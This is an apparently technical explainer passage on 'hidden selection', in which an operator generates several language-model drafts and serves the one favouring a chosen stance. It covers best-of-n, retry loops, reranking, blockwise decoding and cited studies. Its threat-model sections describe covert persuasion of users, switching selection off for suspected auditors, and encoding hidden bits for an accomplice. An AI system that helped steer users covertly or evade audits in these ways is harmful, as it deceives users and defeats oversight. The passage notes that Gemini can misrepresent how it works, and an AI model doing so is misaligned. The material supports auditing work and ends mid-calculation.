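# Hidden selection of a language model's answers as a way for operators to steer its stance

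## How an operator can choose which answers users see

When a user asks the same question twice, a chatbot built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, usually words its two answers differently. On a contested question, the answers can also take different sides. The operator can exploit this variation by generating several answers, keeping the one it prefers and deleting the rest before the user sees them. This practice, called hidden selection, requires no change to the model and no secret instruction, and the model produced every answer that users see.

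The operator runs the system, and may have built the model or may rent it from the company that did. The selection layer is the software that generates complete answers, called drafts, scores them and chooses which one the user sees. An auditor is an outside party that tests the system, usually by sending prompts and reading the answers.

### Why one prompt produces different answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, describes the standard way to turn these scores into probabilities, which is to raise e to the power of each score and divide each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating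 this several hundred times for a 300-word answer.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting it to a probability. Suppose that "Yes" scores one point higher than "No" as the first word of an answer, and that nothing else has a realistic chance. "Yes" then comes up about 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Close to zero, the top-scoring token wins practically every draw, so all drafts come out alike and a selection layer has nothing to choose between. Companies avoid going that low because a model that always took the most likely word would write less creative responses. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, a public explainer last updated in July 2024, gives the example of "peanut butter and", which a model will most likely continue with "jelly". Developers leave the model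 room to pick something like "banana", so the response to a repeated prompt can change.

The random draws start from a number called the seed. The same model with the same prompt, settings and seed produces the same draft, provided the hardware does its arithmetic the same way. A new seed gives a new draft. Choosing one draft out of ten therefore means choosing one seed out of ten, which matters to anyone who later wants to check how an answer was produced.

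Each token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a token drawn early can set the direction of everything after it. If an answer about rent control opens with the tenants who would keep their homes, or with the flats that developers would not build, the following sentences will mostly build on that opening. Neither answer has to contain anything false. Camargo gives the example of a question about regulation, where one answer dwells on consumer protection and accountability, another dwells on compliance costs and lost flexibility, and both are defensible on the facts.

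Counting how often a model takes each side requires a rule for deciding which side an answer is on. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry, models wrote political answers of at most 50 words, and three other models rated each answer on a five-point stance scale without knowing which model had written it. The median of the three ratings became the answer's score, and human annotators checked a subset. An operator could use the same kind of judging model as its scorer, the part of the selection layer that rates each draft, and then slant the answers users see by choosing drafts according to their ratings.

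### How selection differs from other kinds of steering

Operators and developers have several other ways to slant a chatbot. Developers can train the slant into the weights, the numbers that define the model, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. Operators can write a system prompt, instructions the model receives before the user's message. They can also control retrieval, the step that fetches documents for the model to draw on. With deeper access, they can raise the scores of favoured tokens before each token is drawn, or alter the model's internal activations while it writes. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) alters activations by adding a fixed push to the output of two layers at every token position in the prompt and reply, always against the model's own opinion.

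Camargo compares these methods by what they change, what trace they can leave and what they cost to run. The last row of the table applies the same criteria to selection, which Camargo does not include.

| Point of intervention | What changes | Trace it can leave in text | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | None in the prompt | None beyond running the model |
| System prompt | Instructions the model reads | Users may extract it, or it may leak | Low, rising with prompt length |
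| Retrieval | Documents the model reads | Fetched content may show | Low to high |
| Activations | The model's internal state | None in the prompt | Low to moderate |
| Token scores | The odds of each next token | None in the prompt | Low to moderate |
| Selection | Which finished draft reaches the user | None in the prompt | Every additional draft, plus scoring |

Selection takes a lot of computation compared with the other methods in the table, since generating eight drafts takes about eight times as much as generating one. But it requires very little access to the model. An operator must control the machinery that runs a model to change its activations, whereas a business that rents a model over the internet can use selection by calling the model several times and keeping one result.

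Selection also serves each answer exactly as the unmodified model wrote it, so the text has none of the awkwardness that clumsy changes to tokens or activations can cause. However, an operator cannot serve a view that never appears among the drafts. Camargo contrasts outright suppression, which gives certain outputs a probability of zero and so leaves a boundary that outsiders may notice, with steering that makes one framing more common and the other rarer. Selection is usually the milder kind, because a disfavoured answer still gets through whenever all the drafts take the disfavoured side.

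Selecting replies by stance can also protect users. *Advising or Convincing?* tests it as a way to keep a model's own opinions out of its advice. Each conversation has two replies, one ordinary and one steered against the model's opinion. A detector uses the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model disagrees with the user's leaning, and the steered reply replaces the ordinary one only when it predicts disagreement. The researchers assembled the results afterwards from existing runs rather than testing a live system. For the model Ministral, the detector caught 77% of disagreements and wrongly flagged 26% of the other cases. For Muse, the figures were 51% and 34%.

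### What the operator, the user and the auditor can see

In this threat model, the operator does not change the model's weights or the prompt but controls everything between the model and the user. That includes the number of drafts, the random seeds, the scorer and the rule for choosing which draft the user sees. The operator also decides when to use this selection. They might use it only for questions about one election or only in one country, and might turn it off for accounts that appear to belong to auditors.

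The user sees only one answer and cannot learn much by asking the chatbot whether it discarded others. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including when asked how it carries out its functions. Even a model that described itself reliably might be unable to report the selection, because it generates each draft separately and need not receive any information about the other drafts or the scorer.

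The auditor can send prompts as often as budget and rate limits allow, reword them, translate them, and send them from different accounts and places. Some services also return token probabilities, but Camargo notes that many commercial ones return only the sampled text. The auditor cannot see the discarded drafts or the operator's logs. An auditor with a trusted copy of the same model can compare the live service against it. Without a copy, the auditor has only the service's answers, and Camargo proves that an auditor cannot identify from those alone which part of a system caused a bias.

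Hidden selection of answers, as discussed here, is a way to influence ordinary readers, who do not know that anyone is choosing. People sometimes call it a covert channel, but in computer security that term means a concealed route for passing information to an accomplice. An operator could also use the choice among drafts in that way, for instance by picking one of two harmless-looking sentences to encode a 0 or a 1 for someone who knows the code.

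### Measuring the shift with a loaded coin

The stance rate is the share of answers that take a given side, normally measured over a set of prompts. If a model answers yes to a single policy question in half of its drafts and no in the other half, its stance rate for yes on that question is p = 0.5 before selection. An operator who favours yes can generate two drafts each time and show the user a yes if there is one. The user then sees a no only when both drafts are no, which happens a quarter of the time, so the rate after selection is q = 0.75.

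The reference distribution is the model's probabilities without selection, 0.5 for yes and 0.5 for no. The served distribution is the probabilities users face after selection, 0.75 for yes and 0.25 for no. The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. Here it is 0.25, because selection raises the probability of a yes from 0.5 to 0.75.

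Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the same change through ratios. For each possible answer, divide its served probability by its reference probability and take the natural logarithm. Then average those logarithms, weighting each by how often users receive that answer:

KL = 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131

The KL divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions, so that the average is taken over the reference distribution and the ratio is inverted, changes the value to 0.144 nats. If the operator kept generating until a yes appeared, the total variation would rise to 0.5 and the KL divergence to ln 2, about 0.693 nats. The reversed divergence would then be infinite, because the model sometimes answers no without selection, but users would never see that answer.

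Real answers are long texts, so both distributions spread over an enormous number of possible answers. The calculation above gives the full KL divergence only if the operator selects on the yes or no alone. If the scorer also gives higher scores to longer or more confident drafts, selection changes more than the stance, and the divergence between the complete distributions is larger than the yes-or-no figure.

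### Selection layers already in use

Selecting among a model's candidate answers is an ordinary technique. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on a Google dialogue model, describes two versions. Before fine-tuning, the system sampled 16 candidate responses to each message and returned the one with the highest score, which was based on the response's length and its probability under the model. After fine-tuning, the model rated its own candidates. The system removed those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, ranked the rest by quality, and returned the top one. The quality ranking gave sensibleness three times as much weight as either specificity or interestingness.

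OpenAI's question-answering system in *WebGPT* (2021) used best-of-n, which means sampling n answers independently and showing the user the one that scores highest. It sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and scored them with a reward model trained on human comparisons of answers. The method required no further training of the model that wrote the answers. Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to the same model's single answers 68% of the time, so selection alone can make a difference that readers notice. Best-of-n has since become a standard technique. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives it its own heading among the methods for using extra computation at answer time, and gives re-rankers another.

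A simpler design is the retry loop, which samples drafts one at a time until one passes a test or the attempts run out. *Framing the Narrative* uses one to collect usable answers. When the model refused or gave an answer without a readable rating, the researchers resubmitted the prompt up to five more times. An operator would only have to make the loop test for stance instead of usability.

According to Google's overview of Gemini, its consumer product, Gemini drafts several versions of a response. The system checks each version for safety, ranks the remaining ones by quality, and shows the user the highest-scoring version or versions. Google does not explain in the overview how the system scores quality. It does say that Gemini should not endorse a particular viewpoint on controversial political issues, and it describes training as the way to achieve this. A ranking step could serve the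 same policy by preferring balanced drafts, which would already be selection by stance, though toward neutrality.

For a time, Google let users see alternatives to the chosen reply. According to 9to5Google's *Google’s next Bard update brings ‘more variety’ to drafts* (2023), a "view other drafts" button in Bard, as Gemini was then called, showed three responses to the same prompt. Users could see that the model had more than one answer to give, but they couldn't tell from the button whether there were more than three drafts.

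Other products use software to choose which model answers, or run a model several times without necessarily selecting one of the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, from August 2025, describes a router that decides in real time which model handles a request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses parallel computation at answer time. OpenAI tests that setting separately in certain cases because it could materially change the risks, and so acknowledges that results for a model do not always carry over to the system built around it. Willison (2025), in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, quotes Google's description of a mode that generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them. Because a combined answer is not any one of the original drafts, these systems are similar to best-of-n but not necessarily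 instances of it.

Companies also rank responses by things other than quality. Google's *Ranking the available responses*, about its voice product Google Assistant, lists how satisfied earlier users were with a response and how recent it is. Google also discloses that on another manufacturer's device, that manufacturer may handle some requests according to what it decides is the best experience for the user, which lets a commercial partner influence which response the user gets.

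The clearest published case of selection for an operator's own goal comes from the chatbot company Chai Research. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model on signs of engagement in users' conversations, such as whether the user kept replying or asked for a different response. The live app then sampled several replies, four in the first experiments, and sent the user the one with the highest predicted engagement, while the chatbot's weights stayed the same. In randomised comparisons with the same chatbot without the reward model, conversations were up to 70% longer and user retention was more than 30% higher. An operator in this threat model could use nearly the same software to score replies for stance instead of engagement, though the experiment didn't test how far the stance would move.

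### Grok in May 2025, and the missing case of selection for stance

The best-known case of an operator's system pushing a political line involved a change to its prompt. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X. Newsday (2025) reported that the users had asked about topics such as baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said this violated its internal policies and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and stop employees from changing them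 without review.

Outsiders noticed within hours because the intervention was crude. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Golbeck told reporters that someone had evidently hard-coded the answer, since chatbot output is typically random and Grok kept making nearly identical points. Answers chosen by a selection layer would have stayed on the user's topic, because the model wrote them in response to the user's question, and would have kept much of their ordinary variety.

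Publishing prompts would not expose a selection layer either, because the selection happens outside the prompt. Published prompts can also be incomplete. In another episode in July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic material. xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt, but Willison pointed out that the passage did not appear in the company's published prompt history.

A search of research papers found no documented case of an operator choosing drafts for the side they take. This is only weak evidence that nobody does it, because the search did not cover news archives and the public cannot see discarded drafts. Camargo's paper is also conceptual, and does not claim that major providers secretly steer their systems for political or commercial ends.

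*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment on covert persuasion that came closer to hidden answer selection than any known product. Its chatbot argued against participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The slant came from the system prompt, but a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified each inserted argument as natural or forced. If it classified an argument in the closing paragraph of a reply as forced, the software removed that paragraph before the participant saw the reply. The filter cut part of a single draft rather than choosing between drafts, but it removed the passages most likely to reveal the persuasion, and nothing in the reply showed that a paragraph was missing.

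## Best-of-n, retry loops and reranking step by step

A selection layer needs a rule, such as best-of-n or a retry loop, for how many drafts to generate and which one to serve. The calculations below assume that the scorer is always right about which side a draft takes. Real scorers make mistakes, which weakens the steering effect.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n starts with a prompt, a number n and a scorer. The software sends the same prompt to the model n times with different seeds, so no draft affects another. The scorer scores each draft, and the software serves the one with the highest score and deletes the rest. If several drafts tie for the highest score, the software picks one at random, as defined in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). Each answer requires n drafts and n scorings.

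Only the order of the scores matters. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which draft is selected. An operator's scorer therefore only has to rank the drafts correctly, not measure how strongly each one favours a side.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that a user receives a particular answer y. Let F(y) be the probability that a single ordinary draft scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, the probability of serving y is

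P(y served) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

Because the drafts are independent, F(y)^n is the probability that all n of them score no higher than y. This includes the probability that they all score lower than y, meaning y was never drafted, which is F⁻(y)^n. Subtracting it leaves the probability that y is the highest-scoring draft.

One of the examples in the paper has three possible answers with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from least to most preferred. Suppose that they oppose a new tax, weigh both sides and support it, and that the operator wants support. F is then 0.3, 0.9 and 1 for the three answers, and the formula gives these served distributions:

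| Answer | One draft | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the tax | 30% | 9% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Weighs both sides | 60% | 72% | 65% | 35% |
| Supports the tax | 10% | 19% | 34% | 65% |

Balanced answers become more common at first because they replace opposing ones. Their share peaks at two drafts, then falls as supportive drafts turn up more often, and drops below the original 60% at five drafts. With two drafts, the most visible effect is that opposing answers become much rarer.

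### Retry loops

A retry loop needs a prompt, a pass-or-fail test and a cap of n drafts. The software generates a draft and serves it if it passes. Otherwise, it deletes the draft and generates another from the same prompt. If the first n − 1 drafts all fail, it serves the nth whether or not it passes. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in several languages, uses this design with a cap of five. Its software abandons an attempt if its unfinished reasoning fails a check, but accepts the fifth attempt regardless.

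Let p be the probability that a draft takes the operator's side. A draft fails with probability 1 − p, and n drafts in a row fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The user receives a disfavoured answer only in that case, so the rate after selection is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the model takes the operator's side in a fifth of its drafts and the cap is four, all four drafts fail with probability 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41, so the probability that at least one passes is q ≈ 0.59. Four attempts are therefore enough to make a minority position the majority one. Researchers who work on mathematics and coding call this probability coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses the term for the probability that at least one of several attempts at a problem is correct.

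The formula holds for one prompt at a time, and averaging p over many prompts before applying it gives a figure that is too high. In Iyengar's data, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average maths problem 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts. The measured rates for individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. The same applies to stance. Suppose that p is 0.4 on half of an operator's questions and zero on the other half. With a cap of four attempts, the operator gets the stance it wants on 44% of questions, while applying the formula to the average p of 0.2 gives 59%.

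The drafts also have to be independent and come from the same distribution. *Beyond Input Understanding* penalises repetition more heavily on retries than on the first attempt, so its retries come from a different distribution. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) adds high-scoring drafts to the model's input for the next draft. That can find good answers in fewer attempts, but it isn't hidden selection in the sense used here because it changes the input.

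### The same answers for fewer drafts

Best-of-n can also use a pass-or-fail test, by scoring favoured drafts 1 and all others 0. The user then gets a favoured answer whenever at least one of the n drafts is favoured, which again has probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Any given answer is also equally likely under both rules. Best-of-n picks at random among the drafts that pass, while the loop takes the first one that passes. Since the drafts are independent and come from the same distribution, their order carries no information, and taking the first is the same as picking at random. Iyengar's proof uses this idea by giving each draft a random arrival time. An auditor who sees only the text of the answers therefore cannot tell which rule the operator uses.

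Under either rule, selection multiplies the probability of every favoured answer by q/p and that of every disfavoured answer by (1 − q)/(1 − p). With p = 0.2 and n = 4, these factors are 2.95 and 0.51. Answers within each group keep their relative frequencies, so a favoured answer that was twice as common as another favoured answer remains twice as common.

The costs differ, however. The loop always generates a first draft. It generates a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on up to the cap. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses the same sum to count attempts in a capped loop:

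average drafts = 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(n−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p

In the example, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 ≈ 2.95 drafts, compared with four for best-of-n. Best-of-4 generates an average of 0.8 favoured drafts per request but serves only 0.59, because some requests produce two or more. The loop needs fewer drafts because it stops at the first favoured one. It serves every favoured draft it generates, and its average number of drafts is therefore q/p.

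An operator could also remove the cap. Beirami and colleagues call this version rewind-and-repeat, and *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses it as "accept-if-correct". Every served answer then passes the test, but each takes 1/p drafts on average. When p = 0.2 the average is five drafts, though about one request in nine needs more than ten. When p = 0.01 the average is 100, and if the model never produces a draft that favours the operator's side, the loop never ends. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) also counts the checks needed when several must agree before a draft is accepted. If each draft gets two checks and a fifth of drafts pass both, an accepted answer takes an average of five drafts and ten checks.

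Stopping early also reduces the number of drafts needed when the scorer gives graded scores. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) describes a method that decides after each draft whether another is worth generating. On two datasets, it matched the performance of ordinary best-of-n with 15–35% fewer drafts on average. A fixed pass mark is harder to set with graded scores, because a score that is high for one prompt may be ordinary for another. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) addresses this by converting each draft's score into the probability that the draft would beat a new one for the same prompt.

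### Soft reranking and partial selection

An operator who wants a smaller shift can make the choice among drafts partly random. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) scores n drafts, as in ordinary best-of-n, then gives each a weight of e^(score/λ) and serves one with probability equal to its share of the total weight. λ acts like a temperature for whole drafts. When it is close to zero, the highest-scoring draft is almost always served. When it is very large, all the drafts have nearly equal chances, which is almost the same as not selecting. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) multiplies the score by a setting instead of dividing it by λ, and notes that a large negative multiplier picks the lowest-scoring draft. An operator could therefore reverse the slant by making the multiplier negative.

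Suppose that favoured drafts score 1, other drafts score 0 and λ is 0.5. A favoured draft then has a weight of about 7.4, compared with 1 for any other, so a single favoured draft among four is chosen 71% of the time. Averaged over all possible sets of four drafts when p = 0.2, the stance rate rises to 45%, compared with 59% for ordinary best-of-4, which generates the same number of drafts. With these settings, generating more drafts could never raise the rate above 65%, whereas ordinary best-of-n would approach 100%. The size of the scores also matters, unlike in best-of-n, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving λ.

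The operator can also limit the shift by selecting on only some requests. If it selects on a fraction f of them and serves a single ordinary draft for the rest, the overall rate is (1 − f)p + fq. With p = 0.2, using the loop with a cap of four drafts on a quarter of requests gives a rate of 30%, at an average of 1.5 drafts per request. Because the loop serves every favoured draft it generates, reaching 30% takes an average of 1.5 drafts per request however the operator spreads the retries across requests.

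The operator can choose these requests at random or by topic, country or account. *Advising or Convincing?* does something similar when it replaces a reply only if a detector predicts that the model disagrees with the user. If the operator targets a topic that makes up 1% of requests, the loop in the example adds only about 2% to the total number of drafts. Averages would also be misleading, because people asking about that topic would get the favoured side 59% of the time while the rate over all requests would barely change.

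### Selecting block by block

An operator can also select while the model is still writing. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) generate several candidates for the next block of text, each a fixed number of tokens long. A prefix scorer, a model trained to predict how the finished answer will score, rates each candidate. The software keeps the best one and repeats the process from there until the answer ends. Generating six candidates per block produces about as much text as generating six whole drafts, so block-by-block selection saves computation only if it needs fewer candidates than selection among whole drafts.

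Selecting block by block often takes fewer candidates than selecting among whole answers. When Mudgal and colleagues used selection to make answers longer, six candidates per block achieved about the same length as best-of-50, and they report needing up to ten times fewer samples. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two approaches on 1,024 prompts, using blocks of 16 tokens in answers of up to 256 tokens. Four candidates per block beat best-of-16 on its measure of worst-case reward.

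This is because good blocks from different attempts can end up in the same answer. Suppose an answer has ten blocks, and each independently leans the operator's way half the time. Picking the better of two candidates for each block gives an average of 7.5 favourable blocks. An operator choosing among whole drafts would need the best of about twelve to match that average, because few drafts have that many favourable blocks. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a similar model, but cautions that real text is not made of independent parts and that real scores are unlikely to be simple sums.

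The advantage also depends on how well a scorer can judge unfinished text. When Mudgal and colleagues selected for helpfulness and harmlessness, or for summary quality, block-by-block selection improved the results but did not match best-of-n. This may be because their prefix scorers identified the reply people preferred only about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model trained on finished replies. None of these experiments scored stance. An answer's opening often shows which side it will take, which would help an operator, but some answers present one side's case before rejecting it.

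Blocks can also go through a retry loop. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes a method that generates one candidate step at a time and replaces it if its score is too low. If every attempt at a step fails, the method keeps the highest-scoring attempt. It also limits the total number of rejections in an answer and accepts every step after reaching that limit. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) describes a similar cap for each fixed-size segment.

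All block-by-block methods require more access than selection among whole drafts, because the operator must be able to make the model continue a partial answer the operator has chosen. The model does not write the served answer as one uninterrupted draft during that request, but it could have done so without selection, since it sampled each block as a continuation of the text before it.

### Randomness, streaming and delay

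Selection depends on randomness in the model's answers. At temperature zero, all drafts for a given prompt are the same, so p is either 0 or 1 and the formula gives q = p however many drafts the operator generates. Even at higher temperatures, an unusual opening can be impossible because systems typically draw only from the most probable tokens, as *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes. Raising the temperature would add variety, but it would also change the reference distribution and could make the answers less coherent.

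Streaming is a more visible obstacle. Chatbots often display an answer as the model writes it, but a scorer that judges whole answers needs the complete text before the user sees any of it. At 50 tokens per second, a 400-token answer takes eight seconds, and the user would see nothing until then. The software could then release the chosen text gradually to look like ordinary streaming after a slow start. Mudgal and colleagues argue that users would not tolerate the wait for something as long as an essay, and they propose selecting the text block by block instead. At the same speed, a 16-token block takes about a third of a second.

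Generating drafts in parallel shortens the wait but produces more drafts on average than a retry loop, which stops at the first draft that passes. The table compares the rules for p = 0.2, assuming every draft takes the same time and the server can generate a whole batch at once. "Two batches of two" means the software generates a second pair only if both drafts in the first pair fail.

| Rule | Favoured answers | Average drafts | Average wait, in draft times |
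|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-4 in parallel | 59% | 4 | 1 |
| Two batches of two | 59% | 3.28 | 1.64 |
| Retry loop, cap of 4 | 59% | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Retry loop, no cap | 100% | 5 | 5 |

Jacobson and colleagues explain that on real servers, a parallel batch finishes only when its longest draft does, and extra drafts can slow down every other request on the machine. If the server is too full to generate all the drafts at once, some must queue, and the wait approaches the time it would take to generate them one after another. They consider generating drafts strictly one at a time impractical for live services, because users would rarely accept twice the delay to save half the computation.

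Their compromise uses at most two batches. The software generates the first, records its best score and how long it took, and generates a second only if the likely improvement justifies the extra drafts and expected delay. A slow first batch usually means the second would be slow too, so the software accepts a lower score when the server is busy. In simulations, this matched the scores of best-of-n with a lower combined measure of drafts and delay. If an operator used the same rule to select for stance, the slant would tend to weaken when the service slowed down.

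## How far selection can move a stance

How far an operator can shift a stance depends on the share p of drafts that already take the favoured side, the number of drafts n, and the scorer's accuracy. If the scorer makes no errors, best-of-n and the capped retry loop both return an answer on the favoured side with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

### The base rate and the number of drafts

The table gives the rate after selection, assuming that p is the same for every prompt.

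| Rate before selection (p) | 2 drafts | 4 drafts | 16 drafts | 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 36% | 59% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 75% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The operator needs very few drafts when the model splits evenly between stances. A rare stance takes far more, because each of the first few drafts adds only about its base rate p to the share of users who see it. Four drafts raise a 1% stance to only 4%. Serving that stance half the time would take 69 drafts per request, and a 0.1% stance would take 693. Four drafts add the most percentage points at a base rate of about 37%, which they raise to 84%.

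If the model never takes the favoured side, selection cannot produce that stance, however many drafts the operator generates. A very rare stance is almost as hard to select. If each draft has a one-in-a-million chance of taking it, it would appear among 100 drafts in only about one request in 10,000. The operator must also be able to identify the rare draft. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew many attempts at problems, some of which models solved in 1% of attempts or fewer. The attempts included correct solutions, but every selection method in the study stopped improving before 100 samples because the methods could not reliably pick out the rare correct ones.

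In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) give an idea of the base rates an operator might face. They asked eight models to write about 212 political issues, using 1,000 prompt templates taken from real requests and sampling five answers per prompt at temperature 1. Another model rated the stance of each answer on a five-point scale. On more than 70% of the issues, at least half of each model's answers shared a single rating, which could be neutral. The models date from November 2024, so newer ones may have different rates.

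For some issues, the published figures put a limit on p. Answers supporting the legalisation of same-sex marriage outnumbered opposing ones by 91 to 95 percentage points, so at most 4.5% of answers can have opposed it. Best-of-4 with a perfect scorer would raise that to 17% at most. On the death penalty, opposing answers led by 47 to 51 points, so at most 26.5% can have been in favour, and the same selection could raise that to as much as 71%. The same software could therefore reverse a model's usual position on the death penalty but change it much less on same-sex marriage.

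Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They found that the same model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. An overall left–right score would therefore not tell an operator which way a model leans on a particular issue.

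Changing the prompt moves a model's stance further than selection does. When Röttger and colleagues worded the issue negatively, as in "capitalism being bad", GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly or entirely negative texts on 197 of the 212 issues. Strong defaults limited this method too, since the model was less likely to write a purely negative text about an issue it normally wrote about in purely positive terms.

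### How much answers to the same prompt vary

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so a stance rate pooled over many prompts can make selection look more powerful than it is. In the extreme case, some prompts always produce support for a policy and the rest never do, and selection changes nothing. Selection can only use variation between answers to the same wording, because the operator in this threat model does not change the user's wording.

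*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how far selection can move a stance. It covers 11 models in use in early 2026, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten under neutral instructions. A simple classifier, trained to separate the passages for and against, then placed each neutral passage on a scale between the two. Differences between neutral passages from the same combination made up 88% of the total variation on that scale.

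Those ten passages came from ten different wordings, so either the wording or random sampling could explain the spread. The researchers had five of the models write the neutral passages again at temperature zero. The share of variation within combinations barely changed, from 87.3% at the usual temperature of 0.7 to 86.8%, so they concluded that the wording caused the spread.

That comparison is inconclusive because an answer at temperature zero is still a single text, whose slant may differ from the model's average for that wording. Another of their results is more informative about the draws. Across combinations, the average position of the ten passages had a correlation of 0.878 between the two temperatures, even though the prompts were identical. If the passages vary independently, the draw accounts for roughly 30% of the variance within a combination and the wording for the rest. An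 operator would then have some variation to select from, but less than the 88% suggests.

Results from smaller models are similar. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and found that their stances varied little from sample to sample. Rephrasing a question with different syntax moved the stance by about half a point to just over one point on the rating scale.

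Raising a model's temperature helps selection somewhat, but less than one might expect. At temperature 0, the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested on multiple-choice political questions gave almost the same answers each time, with a median agreement above 0.95, where 1 means identical answers. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), models simulated people's political choices. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the study's variance measure only from 0.028 to 0.031, a small gain compared with the shortfall from human variance. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested temperatures up to 2. Higher settings spread the models' choices over more answer options but steadily weakened their overall ideological leaning, so an operator who raised the temperature would get drafts that were more varied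 but more neutral on average.

Models' answers also vary little outside politics. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar content, and measured the similarity of each pair. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to one request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random from the whole collection. Drawing drafts from several models would not necessarily add much variety, because answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

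In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with 15 newer models and got nearly the same average, 0.805, but they dispute what it means. Pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of these pairs exceed 0.8. Two answers on opposite sides of rent control would share much of their vocabulary, so answers with high similarity scores may still give an operator a choice of stances.

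Schaeffer and colleagues' count of ideas is more useful for judging selection. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two main groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, and many rarer images also appeared. An operator who wanted the thief metaphor could raise its share from 4.5% to at most 52% with best-of-16. The true figure could be much lower, because the answers came from 43 models and most of the thief metaphors may have come from a few of them.

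### When the scorer makes mistakes

So far the scorer has always been right. Suppose instead that it accepts 80% of favoured drafts and 20% of unfavoured ones, and that p is 0.2. Out of 100 drafts, 20 are favoured and the scorer accepts 16 of them. The other 80 are unfavoured, and it accepts 16 of those too. Half of the accepted drafts are therefore unfavoured, so even unlimited retries cannot raise the share of favoured answers above 0.50.

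With a cap of four drafts, the rate is lower still. Each draft passes with probability 0.32, so the first three all fail with probability 0.68³ ≈ 0.31. In that case the loop serves the fourth draft regardless, and it has the usual 20% chance of being favoured. Otherwise the user gets an accepted draft, which is favoured half the time:

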